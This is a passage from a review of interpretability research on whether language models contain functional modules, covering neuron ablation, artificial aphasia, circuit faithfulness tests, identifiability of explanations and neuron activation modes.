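In one example with a larger set, Han and colleagues zeroed the top 5% of language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B and asked it how heat affects a rubber band. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they instead zeroed the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons, its grammar was fine but its physics was wrong. The example covers only one question.

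### Do shared formats explain the separation?

Tasks in the same domain often look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template that gives two solved examples before the problem. Five of the eight language tasks depend on whether something is singular or plural. Neurons that respond to a template or to grammatical number could produce some of the overlap, even if the model had no general system for physics or language.

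Han and colleagues tested whether similar wording could account for the result. They grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and measured how well the groups matched the four domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. Grouping by the best measure of similarity in meaning scored 0.39, and grouping by the model's own representations of the input words scored 0.04. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. This extra overlap was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations for three of the measures but 0.14 for the measure that compared whole sentences, so similar meaning probably accounts for part of the pattern.

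Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the others. The neurons it used for language were separate from those it used for the other tasks, but there was little separation among the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the division depends on a model being able to solve the tasks and does not come from the prompts alone. However, GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so the method had few differences in its answers to trace. It would probably have found little separation whatever causes the division in larger models. In a larger model whose answers do differ between versions, the division could still come partly from the format of the tasks.

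The controls compare prompts, so they don't rule out an effect of the answers. Because the method scores neurons just before the answer, a neuron that promotes digits could rank highly in every arithmetic task, and one that promotes emotion words could rank highly in several social tasks. There is some evidence that the answers don't fully explain the separation. Mathematics and computer code shared more neurons with each other than with tasks in other domains, even though the answers to many of the code problems are ordinary words. A direct test would put physical and social problems into the same template with the same possible answers, and also put each problem into several templates. If the separation reflects reasoning, the highly ranked neurons should depend on the kind of problem rather than the template.

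Han and colleagues fixed the four domains in advance, using what is known about the brain. This prevented them from drawing the boundaries to suit the results, which is a risk when clusters are named afterwards. But many of the tasks have no brain-imaging data of their own, so their assignment to a brain network is a hypothesis. The researchers also set the clustering to return four groups. Those groups fit the planned domains well, but this can't show whether a model has four modules, or whether it treats arithmetic, logic and code as three separate abilities.

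### Does any single problem use the whole module?

Each set of neurons is chosen by combining their effects across hundreds or thousands of problems. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the score of the right answer on 20 problems out of 1,000, and another adds 0.01 on all of them. Their totals are 20 and 10, so the first neuron ranks higher although it does nothing on 98% of problems. A list of top neurons could consist largely of neurons like the first, in which case each problem would use only a small part of the "module".

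Li and Subramani found that only about 4% of the neurons important for a single example recurred across examples of the same task. This figure may not apply to much larger models or to neurons selected by a different method.

The interventions of Han and colleagues provide some evidence that different problems use the same neurons. Replacing neurons selected on one task affected other tasks in the same domain, which couldn't happen if each neuron served only the problems used to select it. But the experimenters replaced more than a thousand neurons at once, and the average loss would look the same if different problems depended on different neurons in the set. One could test this by finding the smallest subset whose replacement changes the answer to each problem, then comparing the subsets across problems. If they overlap little, the "formal reasoning neurons" would be a group that shares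 a topic, and the functional modules would be smaller groups within it.

### Is there one system for grammar?

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is the ability to produce well-formed language, which covers grammar and word forms but not formal reasoning. Functional competence covers what people use language for, including reasoning, knowledge of the world and understanding other people. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether formal competence has its own circuits.

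Researchers searched for circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five models. If a model had a single language system like the brain's, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with each other and very little with those for functional tasks. The formal circuits did overlap little with the functional ones, but they also overlapped little with each other.

This result may be compatible with the language neurons of Han and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. The 9.9% overlap between language tasks is ten times their overlap with other domains, but it is still low, since it means that two language tasks share about 18% of their top neurons. The two teams also compared different parts of the models, and the large share of tasks about singular and plural may have raised the overlap.

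Hanna and colleagues found a clearer separation between formal and functional tasks when they tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. Circuits performed other tasks of the same type better than tasks of the other type. Measuring only the overlap between circuits would have missed this, as it would have for the string operations that Mondorf and colleagues studied.

### Artificial aphasia

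Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, comes in forms that might correspond to smaller modules within language. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Several groups have tried to reproduce these patterns in language models by ablation, which they call lesioning.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, and on the scrambled text that broken models produce. The experimenters then asked a model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and zeroed attention heads until the classifier recognised the target, which was Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any kind. Finally, they restored every head that the effect did not require. Across 11 models,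 two tasks and three targets, the search found a set of heads that produced the target in 54 of the 66 combinations.

The lesions for different types overlapped substantially. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads. In total, they shared three times as many heads as chance would predict. When the experimenters removed heads one at a time, the removals that made the output more Broca-like usually also made it more Wernicke-like (median rank correlation 0.93).

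The lesions also produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to prompts that the search had not used. They did damage the models' language in general, lowering the median score on a short test of comprehension and repetition from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. A Broca lesion is therefore a set of heads whose removal made one story sound like Broca's aphasia. Experimenters who looked only at that story could easily have concluded that they had found a grammar module.

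Adding a direction to the residual stream worked better than lesions. The experimenters computed the average difference between a model's activity on patients' transcripts and on those of healthy speakers, and added it while the model wrote. The classifier labeled 67 of 153 answers to new prompts as the intended type, compared with 1 of 139 when the same models were lesioned. So the models distinguish the two types of speech, and the distinction can affect what they write, but it doesn't seem to be located in separate groups of heads.

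Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed some or all of the weights in one matrix at a time in five models with about a billion parameters each. They did not try to produce a particular type of aphasia. They had another language model check more than 112,000 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. Damage to MLP blocks led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while damage to attention affected fluency and word sounds more.

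MLP damage and attention damage produced reliably different symptoms, but the difference was small. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage, and the two symptom profiles differed by 3.7 percentage points overall. The overall difference rose to 8.1 points when Roll and colleagues zeroed the whole matrix. In a 7-billion-parameter model, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, so larger models may have enough redundancy to hide such differences.

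The damaged models did not closely resemble patients. They got stuck in repetitive loops in 43.4% of outputs, compared with 10.9% of human texts, but the meaning of their outputs was unclear less often. Symptoms that tend to occur together in patients mostly did not do so in the models. Among texts that speech specialists had checked by hand, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classic syndrome, while none of the 255 model texts did.

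### Attention heads in vision-language models

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied models that process images as well as text in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. They broke 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 smaller steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions, such as recognising objects, recalling facts or doing arithmetic. For every function, they trained a probe on each attention head to distinguish steps that need the function from steps that don't. They then almost silenced the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes by multiplying their output by a small number such as 0.001.

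When Jiang and colleagues silenced the chosen heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model got 1.3% of the inference steps correct, compared with 85.3% when they silenced the same number of random heads. Silencing a function's own heads also impaired it more than silencing another function's heads. The chosen heads therefore matter, at least on the dataset used to define the functions.

The results on outside benchmarks were much less consistent. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the object-recognition heads, accuracy on questions about everyday images fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but changed by 3 points or less in the other five models. Silencing the arithmetic heads reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems about images from 94% to 0% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 93% to 13% in another model. Of the remaining four models, one lost 11 points, one gained 9 and two hardly changed, though those two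 had scored only 14% before silencing. In most of these models, the heads that probing identified as specialised do not seem to be essential for the corresponding ability on outside benchmarks.

In one model, 18% of the chosen heads were on the list for more than one function. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that some heads connect several functions. But the lists overlap less than they would by chance. If each of the eight lists were a random tenth of the heads, about 33% of the listed heads would be on more than one. The selection method favors low overlap, because a head that contributed equally to all eight functions would not help a probe tell them apart and would probably never make a list.

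### Models with built-in experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP block with many separate, smaller blocks called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. Designers use this arrangement mainly to save computation, and they usually don't assign subjects to the experts.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, with a dense model from the same family. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. They trained copies of both models on transcripts of Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia and ranked the experts, or the MLP neurons in the dense model, by how much their weights contributed to this training. Then they damaged up to 2% of these units in the original models and gave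 the models a text version of a clinical test scored from 0 to 100.

In both models, damaging the chosen units lowered the score more than damaging the same number of random units. In the dense model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster than the Broca lesion, and the gap was widest when around 2% of the experts, or about 20, were damaged. Wang and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that functions are easier to separate in a mixture-of-experts model.

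A gap in the overall score is weak evidence of separate functions, because one lesion could be more severe than the other. Following Shallice's argument about patients, stronger evidence would show that each lesion does more damage than the other to a different ability. Wang and colleagues give example answers that suggest this pattern. When asked how it was, OLMoE with a Broca lesion replied only "Yes", while Wernicke lesions tended to produce irrelevant or empty text. Scores for each part of the clinical test would be more convincing than examples. The router also complicates the comparison, since it may keep sending tokens to a damaged expert when a healthy one could have handled them.

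Designers can go further and train particular experts for particular abilities. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 model, *Mixture of cognitive reasoners*, whose experts specialise along the lines of brain networks. This specialisation preserved the model's reasoning performance and made it easier to interpret and steer. Han and colleagues suggest that ordinary models might develop separate neurons because separation keeps different computations, and the learning of different skills, from interfering with each other. The brain may use few neurons at a time to save energy, but nothing in a language model's training penalises activity. If interference is the reason, one might expect built-in separation to improve performance, but the 2026 model shows only that separation need not reduce it.

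Models with assigned experts could also help test the methods in this section. Their designers know which expert should handle social reasoning, so they can check whether a localizer or attribution patching finds it. They would still have to ablate that expert, because training it on social problems doesn't stop the rest of the model from learning to solve them too.

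## Can incompatible accounts of a network pass the same tests?

Suppose a designer ablates the expert for social reasoning and the model loses that ability, as expected. The claim that this expert is a social module has passed a test, but a different account of the model might have passed it too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. If we are only ever told the sum of two numbers, the sum is identifiable but the two numbers are not, however many times we are told it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one under consideration that passes the chosen tests.

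### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) used networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tried two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in every way consistent with the neurons' activity. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network. A set of locations passes only if the algorithm predicts the outcome of every swap.

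The first strategy produced 85 circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, or more than 45,000 explanations. The second strategy was tested on this network with only two algorithms. Both passed, with 159 possible sets of locations in total.

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In another XOR network, four algorithms passed the swap test, but two of them can use the same neurons and differ only in which state of a neuron they call 1. Something similar happens in one of that network's circuits, where a neuron receives two signals. The first is 1 unless both of the network's inputs are 1, and the second is 1 only if both are 0. Under one labelling the neuron computes the OR of the two signals, and under another it copies the first. These labels disagree only when the first signal is 0 and the second is 1, and no input produces that combination.

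Other differences are harder to dismiss. In the same network, one algorithm passed the tests with its OR step assigned to either of two neurons. A researcher who stopped after the first success would have reported one neuron as the location of that step, even though the evidence did not favour it over the other.

The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one set of locations for an algorithm. Preferring the smallest circuits did not narrow the candidates to one either.

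Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because fewer neurons were available for each gate. A language model has far more neurons but also far more tasks, so it is hard to predict how many explanations would fit one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the tests.

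### Ambiguous evidence and redundant networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tries to explain why false or competing explanations are so easy to find. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for chance matches.

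The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT language model whose weights are random. The experimenters gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activity patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold for significance, and a probe could also predict the sentiment to some extent. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to remove, because the words themselves carry information about sentiment and random layers can pass it on.

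Several explanations can fit the same network for two reasons. The first, which the paper calls underspecification, mainly affects probes and other methods that only observe or predict. Many classifiers can fit the same records of activity, and the records don't show which of them, if any, corresponds to a step in the computation. The second, overdetermination, mainly affects interventions. When several pathways are each sufficient to produce a behavior, an account of any one of them can pass.

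Restricting the allowed explanations, for example to very simple probes, reduces underspecification. Overdetermination calls for more varied interventions. The paper illustrates this with a simplified version of the network that outputs the larger of $p$ and $q$. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1, two neurons A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. To test a circuit, the experimenter sets every neuron outside it to zero.

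| Neurons in the circuit | Right output on ordinary inputs? | Predicted output if $X=0$ and A is set to 1 | Predicted output if $X=0$ and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | No | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits pass on ordinary inputs. The usual preference for smaller circuits would rule out the one with both neurons and leave the other two tied. But the actual network outputs 1 under both of the extra interventions in the last two columns, so only the circuit with both neurons describes it correctly.

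Adding interventions can never increase the number of accounts that fit perfectly. In this network, it is obvious which interventions to add, but in a large model, a backup may work only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it. Swaps don't fully solve the problem either, since Sutter and colleagues could align an algorithm with random networks when they allowed flexible maps.

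### Comparing a result with randomised networks

One safeguard is to run the whole analysis again on networks that cannot contain the mechanism in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making $B$ copies of the network with random weights, applying the same method to each, and computing

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network}}{B+1}.$$

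A small $p$ means that random networks rarely give such a good result. With 20 copies, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/21$, about 0.048, so even so few copies can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

The experimenters applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each time. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since a word's identity already reveals a lot about its part of speech.

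The third probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time the experimenters kept the model's trained representations of the input tokens and randomised only the later blocks. The token representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the probe could still account for 38% after the last random block. The trained model's final layers did reliably better than the random ones, so training had added something to what the tokens supplied. If the experimenters had compared the trained model only with guessing, they would have attributed all the location information to the later layers.

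Comparisons with different random copies rule out different explanations. Randomising one block tests whether that block matters, and a partly trained copy can show whether a result depends on the later stages of training. But as the paper acknowledges, fitting the trained network better than a random one is an easy test to pass. This test gives no reason to choose between two accounts that both fit the trained network far better than any random one.

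### Circuit scores and the choice of test

Researchers may also disagree about which circuit passes because they run slightly different tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two the same. They also retested the circuit for two-name sentences in GPT-2 small. The researchers who found this circuit had replaced everything outside it with average activity and reported that it kept 87% of the correct name's lead over the other name.

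When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the score was typically well over 100%. The score fell when they substituted activity from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word position instead of only those outside the circuit's description. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

The circuit's score even depended on whether percentages were calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the correct name leads by 4 on one sentence and by 1 on another in the full model, and by 2 on both when only the circuit remains. The average lead falls from 2.5 to 2, so the circuit keeps 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The original study averaged the leads first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores. Scores also varied widely between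 sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual examples.

Some of these disagreements arise because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". They knew how it worked because a program called Tracr had compiled its weights from a short piece of code. One connection carries only the positions of the symbols. Replacing its activity with zero destroys that information, so by this test the connection belongs to the circuit. Replacing it with activity from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so by this second test the connection doesn't belong. Three search methods appeared to miss part of the circuit when the answer key was based on zeroing and the searches used swaps. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once the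 key was based on swaps too.

In GPT-2, zero ablation, which replaces activations with zero, can also test the components that make the model produce a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves what those components contribute, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. A claim that a circuit is "the" module for two-name sentences is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement value.

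*MIB* later responded to these problems by fixing the input that supplies the swapped activity for each example, so that everyone runs the same test. It scores a circuit $C$ by

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the difference between two answers' logits, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. It then calculates two summaries over circuits of many sizes. One is the average of $f$, which rewards circuits that perform well. The other is the average distance between $f$ and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the model. A circuit that leaves out the heads that lower the right answer's logit may do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

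### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit should have between a 40% and a 60% chance of scoring higher than the full model.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on an example should be unrelated to the full model's score.
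- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied the tests to six circuits, including two that Tracr had compiled.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
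| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two-name sentences | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a range of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the first two tests means only that the researchers did not detect a difference or a relationship, and they did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one. The failures are more informative because they show that even the best-known circuits leave out something relevant to the task, include something unnecessary, or both.

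These circuits were still much better than random ones. The two-name and year circuits matched the full model better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the two-name circuit's connections without making it less faithful. They could remove about 50% from the year circuit, so the published circuit and one half its size did equally well on this measure.

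Oddly, removing the two-name or year circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the researchers replaced activity with activity from altered sentences, but not when they replaced it with zeros. A large effect from removing a circuit is therefore not enough to show that the circuit is good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* later described these tests as the closest existing version of what it recommends, and extended the approach to probes and other methods. However, comparing a circuit with random ones cannot rule out a well-chosen rival that would pass just as easily.

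### Locating a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found little support for the assumption that the place where a researcher finds a fact stored in a network is a good place to change it. Some editing methods rely on this assumption. The study tested it in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds random noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the original activity in a few neighbouring layers. For instance, noise in the words "The Space Needle" can lower the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raises the probability to 0.462, those layers have recovered half of the loss, so their tracing effect is 0.5.

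Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that the model knew, restoring five MLP layers at a time. They then used an editing method called ROME at each of nine layers to make the model give a false answer. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

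The last pair of numbers may understate the value of tracing. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The team therefore tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most for an artificial goal that used the same noisy input as tracing.

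They suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some do. All layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit to a layer that normally contributes little to a fact can still override it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was originally stored in the edited layer. The tracing results may still correctly show where the model carries the information. In the terms of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the size of a tracing effect is identifiable, but the claim that one layer is the location of the mechanism is not, because other layers may be sufficient too.

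### Networks with a known mechanism

We can check a method's answers only if we already know the right ones. Tracr provides networks that follow known algorithms, but most of their weights are zero, so a method that works on them might fail on an ordinary network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers that also follow known algorithms but have more realistic weights.

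Training rewarded each network for solving the task. It also rewarded the network when swapping activity in a part assigned to a step of the algorithm had the effect the algorithm predicts, and when swapping activity in any other part left the output unchanged. Without this last reward, unassigned parts often helped compute the answer, even though the assigned parts passed every swap test.

The team then ran five search methods on 16 of the networks and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and drops those that have little effect, did best. EAP-IG, which Li and Subramani also used, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, but basic attribution patching did poorly. Gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because of how the networks were trained, so the basic method might do better on other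 networks.

The known mechanisms are open to doubt. Gupta and colleagues defined them with swaps, but under zero ablation, parts outside the intended circuit also affected the output. They note that this could mean the circuits are not entirely true, although zero ablation is also widely considered unreliable. Training a network to implement one algorithm also doesn't rule out others that pass the same swap tests. And because each network is tiny and performs only one task, success on these networks doesn't guarantee success on a language model, though failure would be a bad sign.

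*MIB* includes one network of this kind, trained on two-name sentences, alongside four ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Methods that estimate effects from gradients and methods that learn masks were best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search was best at finding a variable in a layer's activity, while sparse features were no better than single neurons. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it is trained to make swaps succeed, and the benchmark scores methods by swaps. Since the actual mechanisms in the ordinary models are unknown, these rankings show which methods find faithful circuits and controllable variables, but not which ones find the actual mechanism.

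### The actual mechanism or a useful account

Realists believe that a network runs a particular algorithm and that interpretability research should discover it. Neural networks seem a promising case for this view because researchers can read every weight and intervene anywhere. If two incompatible accounts pass the same tests, a realist concludes that at least one is wrong and looks for a test to separate them. Such a test is also useful in practice, because accounts that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on new ones. For example, Drori's pronoun circuits performed well until both names had the same gender.

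Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network. They can point to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stating an explanation's purpose can also resolve disputes like the one over the interpretability illusion. A patch that activates a dormant pathway may be a good way to control a network but a bad description of how it normally works.

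*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours a demanding form of pragmatism. Researchers have to declare which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Which explanation is best is then a matter of fact, and if several tie, researchers should report them all. The paper adds that realists need identifiability even more than pragmatists do, because evidence that fits several algorithms cannot show which one is true.

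The editing experiments show that pragmatists, who judge an account by its usefulness, need to specify the use. Causal tracing is useful for predicting what happens when someone restores activity, but not for choosing where to edit. Realists have a different problem. A network's heads, neurons and weights may each support a correct description, as Williams and colleagues argue, in which case there is no one true set of modules to find.

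For a realist, a module is a group of parts that performs its function when the network runs normally. In the network where neurons A and B both copy the input, both qualify, so an account that mentions only one is incomplete. The dormant neuron in Makelov and colleagues' copying network does not qualify, because it normally carries no information.

A pragmatist would count a group as a module if treating it as a unit gives the right answers for a stated purpose. Neuron A alone is enough for monitoring the input, but blocking the signal requires a module that contains both A and B. The dormant neuron could be a module for steering the output, and a layer that stores nothing about Seattle could be part of a module for editing where the model places the Space Needle.

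## What would show that a functional mode is causally operative?

A module is a fixed set of parts that an experimenter can remove to see what fails, but a functional mode is only one of the ways those parts work. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Colorado" neuron in a language model that also has a rare "tornado" mode. Ablating the neuron would remove both modes. On ordinary text, most of the damage would probably come from losing the common mode, so the experimenter would learn almost nothing about the rare one.

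The small network that used one hidden neuron to add either $a$ and $b$ or $c$ and $d$ was easier to test because the neuron's two roles had separate input weights, so a weight mask could block one and spare the other. A neuron in a language model reads from the residual stream, where many signals share the same dimensions, so usually none of its weights belong to a single mode. The experimenter has to leave the neuron in place and block particular firings (times when its activity is strongly positive or negative). This requires a rule for deciding which firings belong to which mode, and a bad rule can make the result meaningless.

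### One output, several roles

Many recent language models use gated neurons. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate $g$ and an input $u$, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The neuron's activity therefore depends on the signs of both sums.

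| Gate $g$ | Input $u$ | Activity $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 |

Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting these neurons, and note that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. A researcher who looks only at the texts with the highest positive activity will miss anything the neuron does when its activity is negative.

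When the neuron's activity is $a$, it adds $a\,\mathbf{w}$ to the stream, where $\mathbf{w}$ is a fixed list of numbers. If its activity is 5 in both a sentence about Colorado and a sentence about a tornado, it adds the same thing both times, and swapping the two activations would change nothing. The modes can differ only in what causes the neuron to fire and in how the rest of the network responds, so ordinary activation patching of a single neuron can't distinguish them.

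The same output can have different effects in different contexts, because raising a token's logit noticeably changes its probability only if the token is already plausible. Suppose the neuron raises the logits of both "Denver" and "funnel" by 2. In a sentence about state capitals, this might raise the probability of "Denver" from 0.3 to about 0.76, while "funnel" goes from one in a million to still less than one in 100,000. In a sentence about storms, the reverse could happen. The neuron would then seem to have two functions, although it changes the logits in the same way in both sentences.

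### Finding modes from a neuron's interactions

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and defined a neuron's roles by its interactions with other neurons. For a given firing, they traced the small circuit of earlier neurons that drove the neuron and later neurons that used its output. They then clustered the circuits from many firings, and each cluster is a mode.

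*NeuronScope* (2026) instead defines modes by the texts that strongly activate a neuron. One language-model agent proposes explanations of these texts, a second breaks the explanations into simpler ones, and a third groups them by meaning. This method can separate firings that have the same effect, or combine firings that merely occur in similar texts. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) gives the example of a Titanic neuron to which an automated tool had assigned several unrelated jobs. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

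Clustering interactions is closer to a test of function because it accounts for how the network uses each firing of a neuron. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more causally important than the others. The remaining neurons had only a few important modes.

The exact number of modes depends on the researcher's choices. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on the weakest firing that counts and on whether, for instance, related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. A clustering algorithm can also split a role that varies gradually across contexts, so finding two clusters is not enough to show that the neuron switches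 between two modes.

### Removing the weakest activations

To find out which of the expert neurons' activations matter, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% to zero in each run of the model. This raised the loss by only 2.9%. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Tigges and colleagues also report that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

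The ablation shows that the strongest activations are nearly sufficient for predicting ordinary text, so a researcher can look for modes among those first. It does not test the modes, because the experimenters chose which activations to keep by their strength. The result would be the same regardless of how many modes each remaining neuron had.

An average can also hide severe damage in rare cases. Suppose a model's average loss is 2.00 and rises by 2.9%, or 0.058. If all the damage fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, which would make the correct token about 330 times less likely. A rare mode could be essential on those tokens and still have little effect on the average.

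inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, examined how far the sparsity result generalises. The Goodfire experiment had kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts, but it had not ablated anything in the shared expert, which processes every token. With the shared expert included, about 18% of the active neurons remained. When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the original figure suggests.

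The same study repeated the test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every firing had a clear description, explaining one prediction completely could require combining hundreds of thousands of these descriptions.

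The router may also affect how many modes researchers see. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. A neuron might therefore seem to have one mode because it never receives the inputs that would reveal another. In the Goodfire model, the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on it.

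Neurons are still reasonable candidates for causal analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features learned by a separate network. Tracing circuits among neurons also identified neurons with causal effects. If neurons are good enough units, researchers can study the model directly and avoid errors introduced by the separate network.

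### Restoring a neuron from words

A more direct test by Tigges and colleagues checks whether a verbal description of a neuron is accurate enough to stand in for its activity:

1. AI agents experiment on the neuron and write a description of it.
2. The experimenters ablate the neuron and measure the damage to the model's predictions.
3. Another model reads the description and a text, and estimates how strongly the neuron would fire at each token.
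4. The experimenters use these estimates in place of the missing activity and measure how much of the damage disappears.

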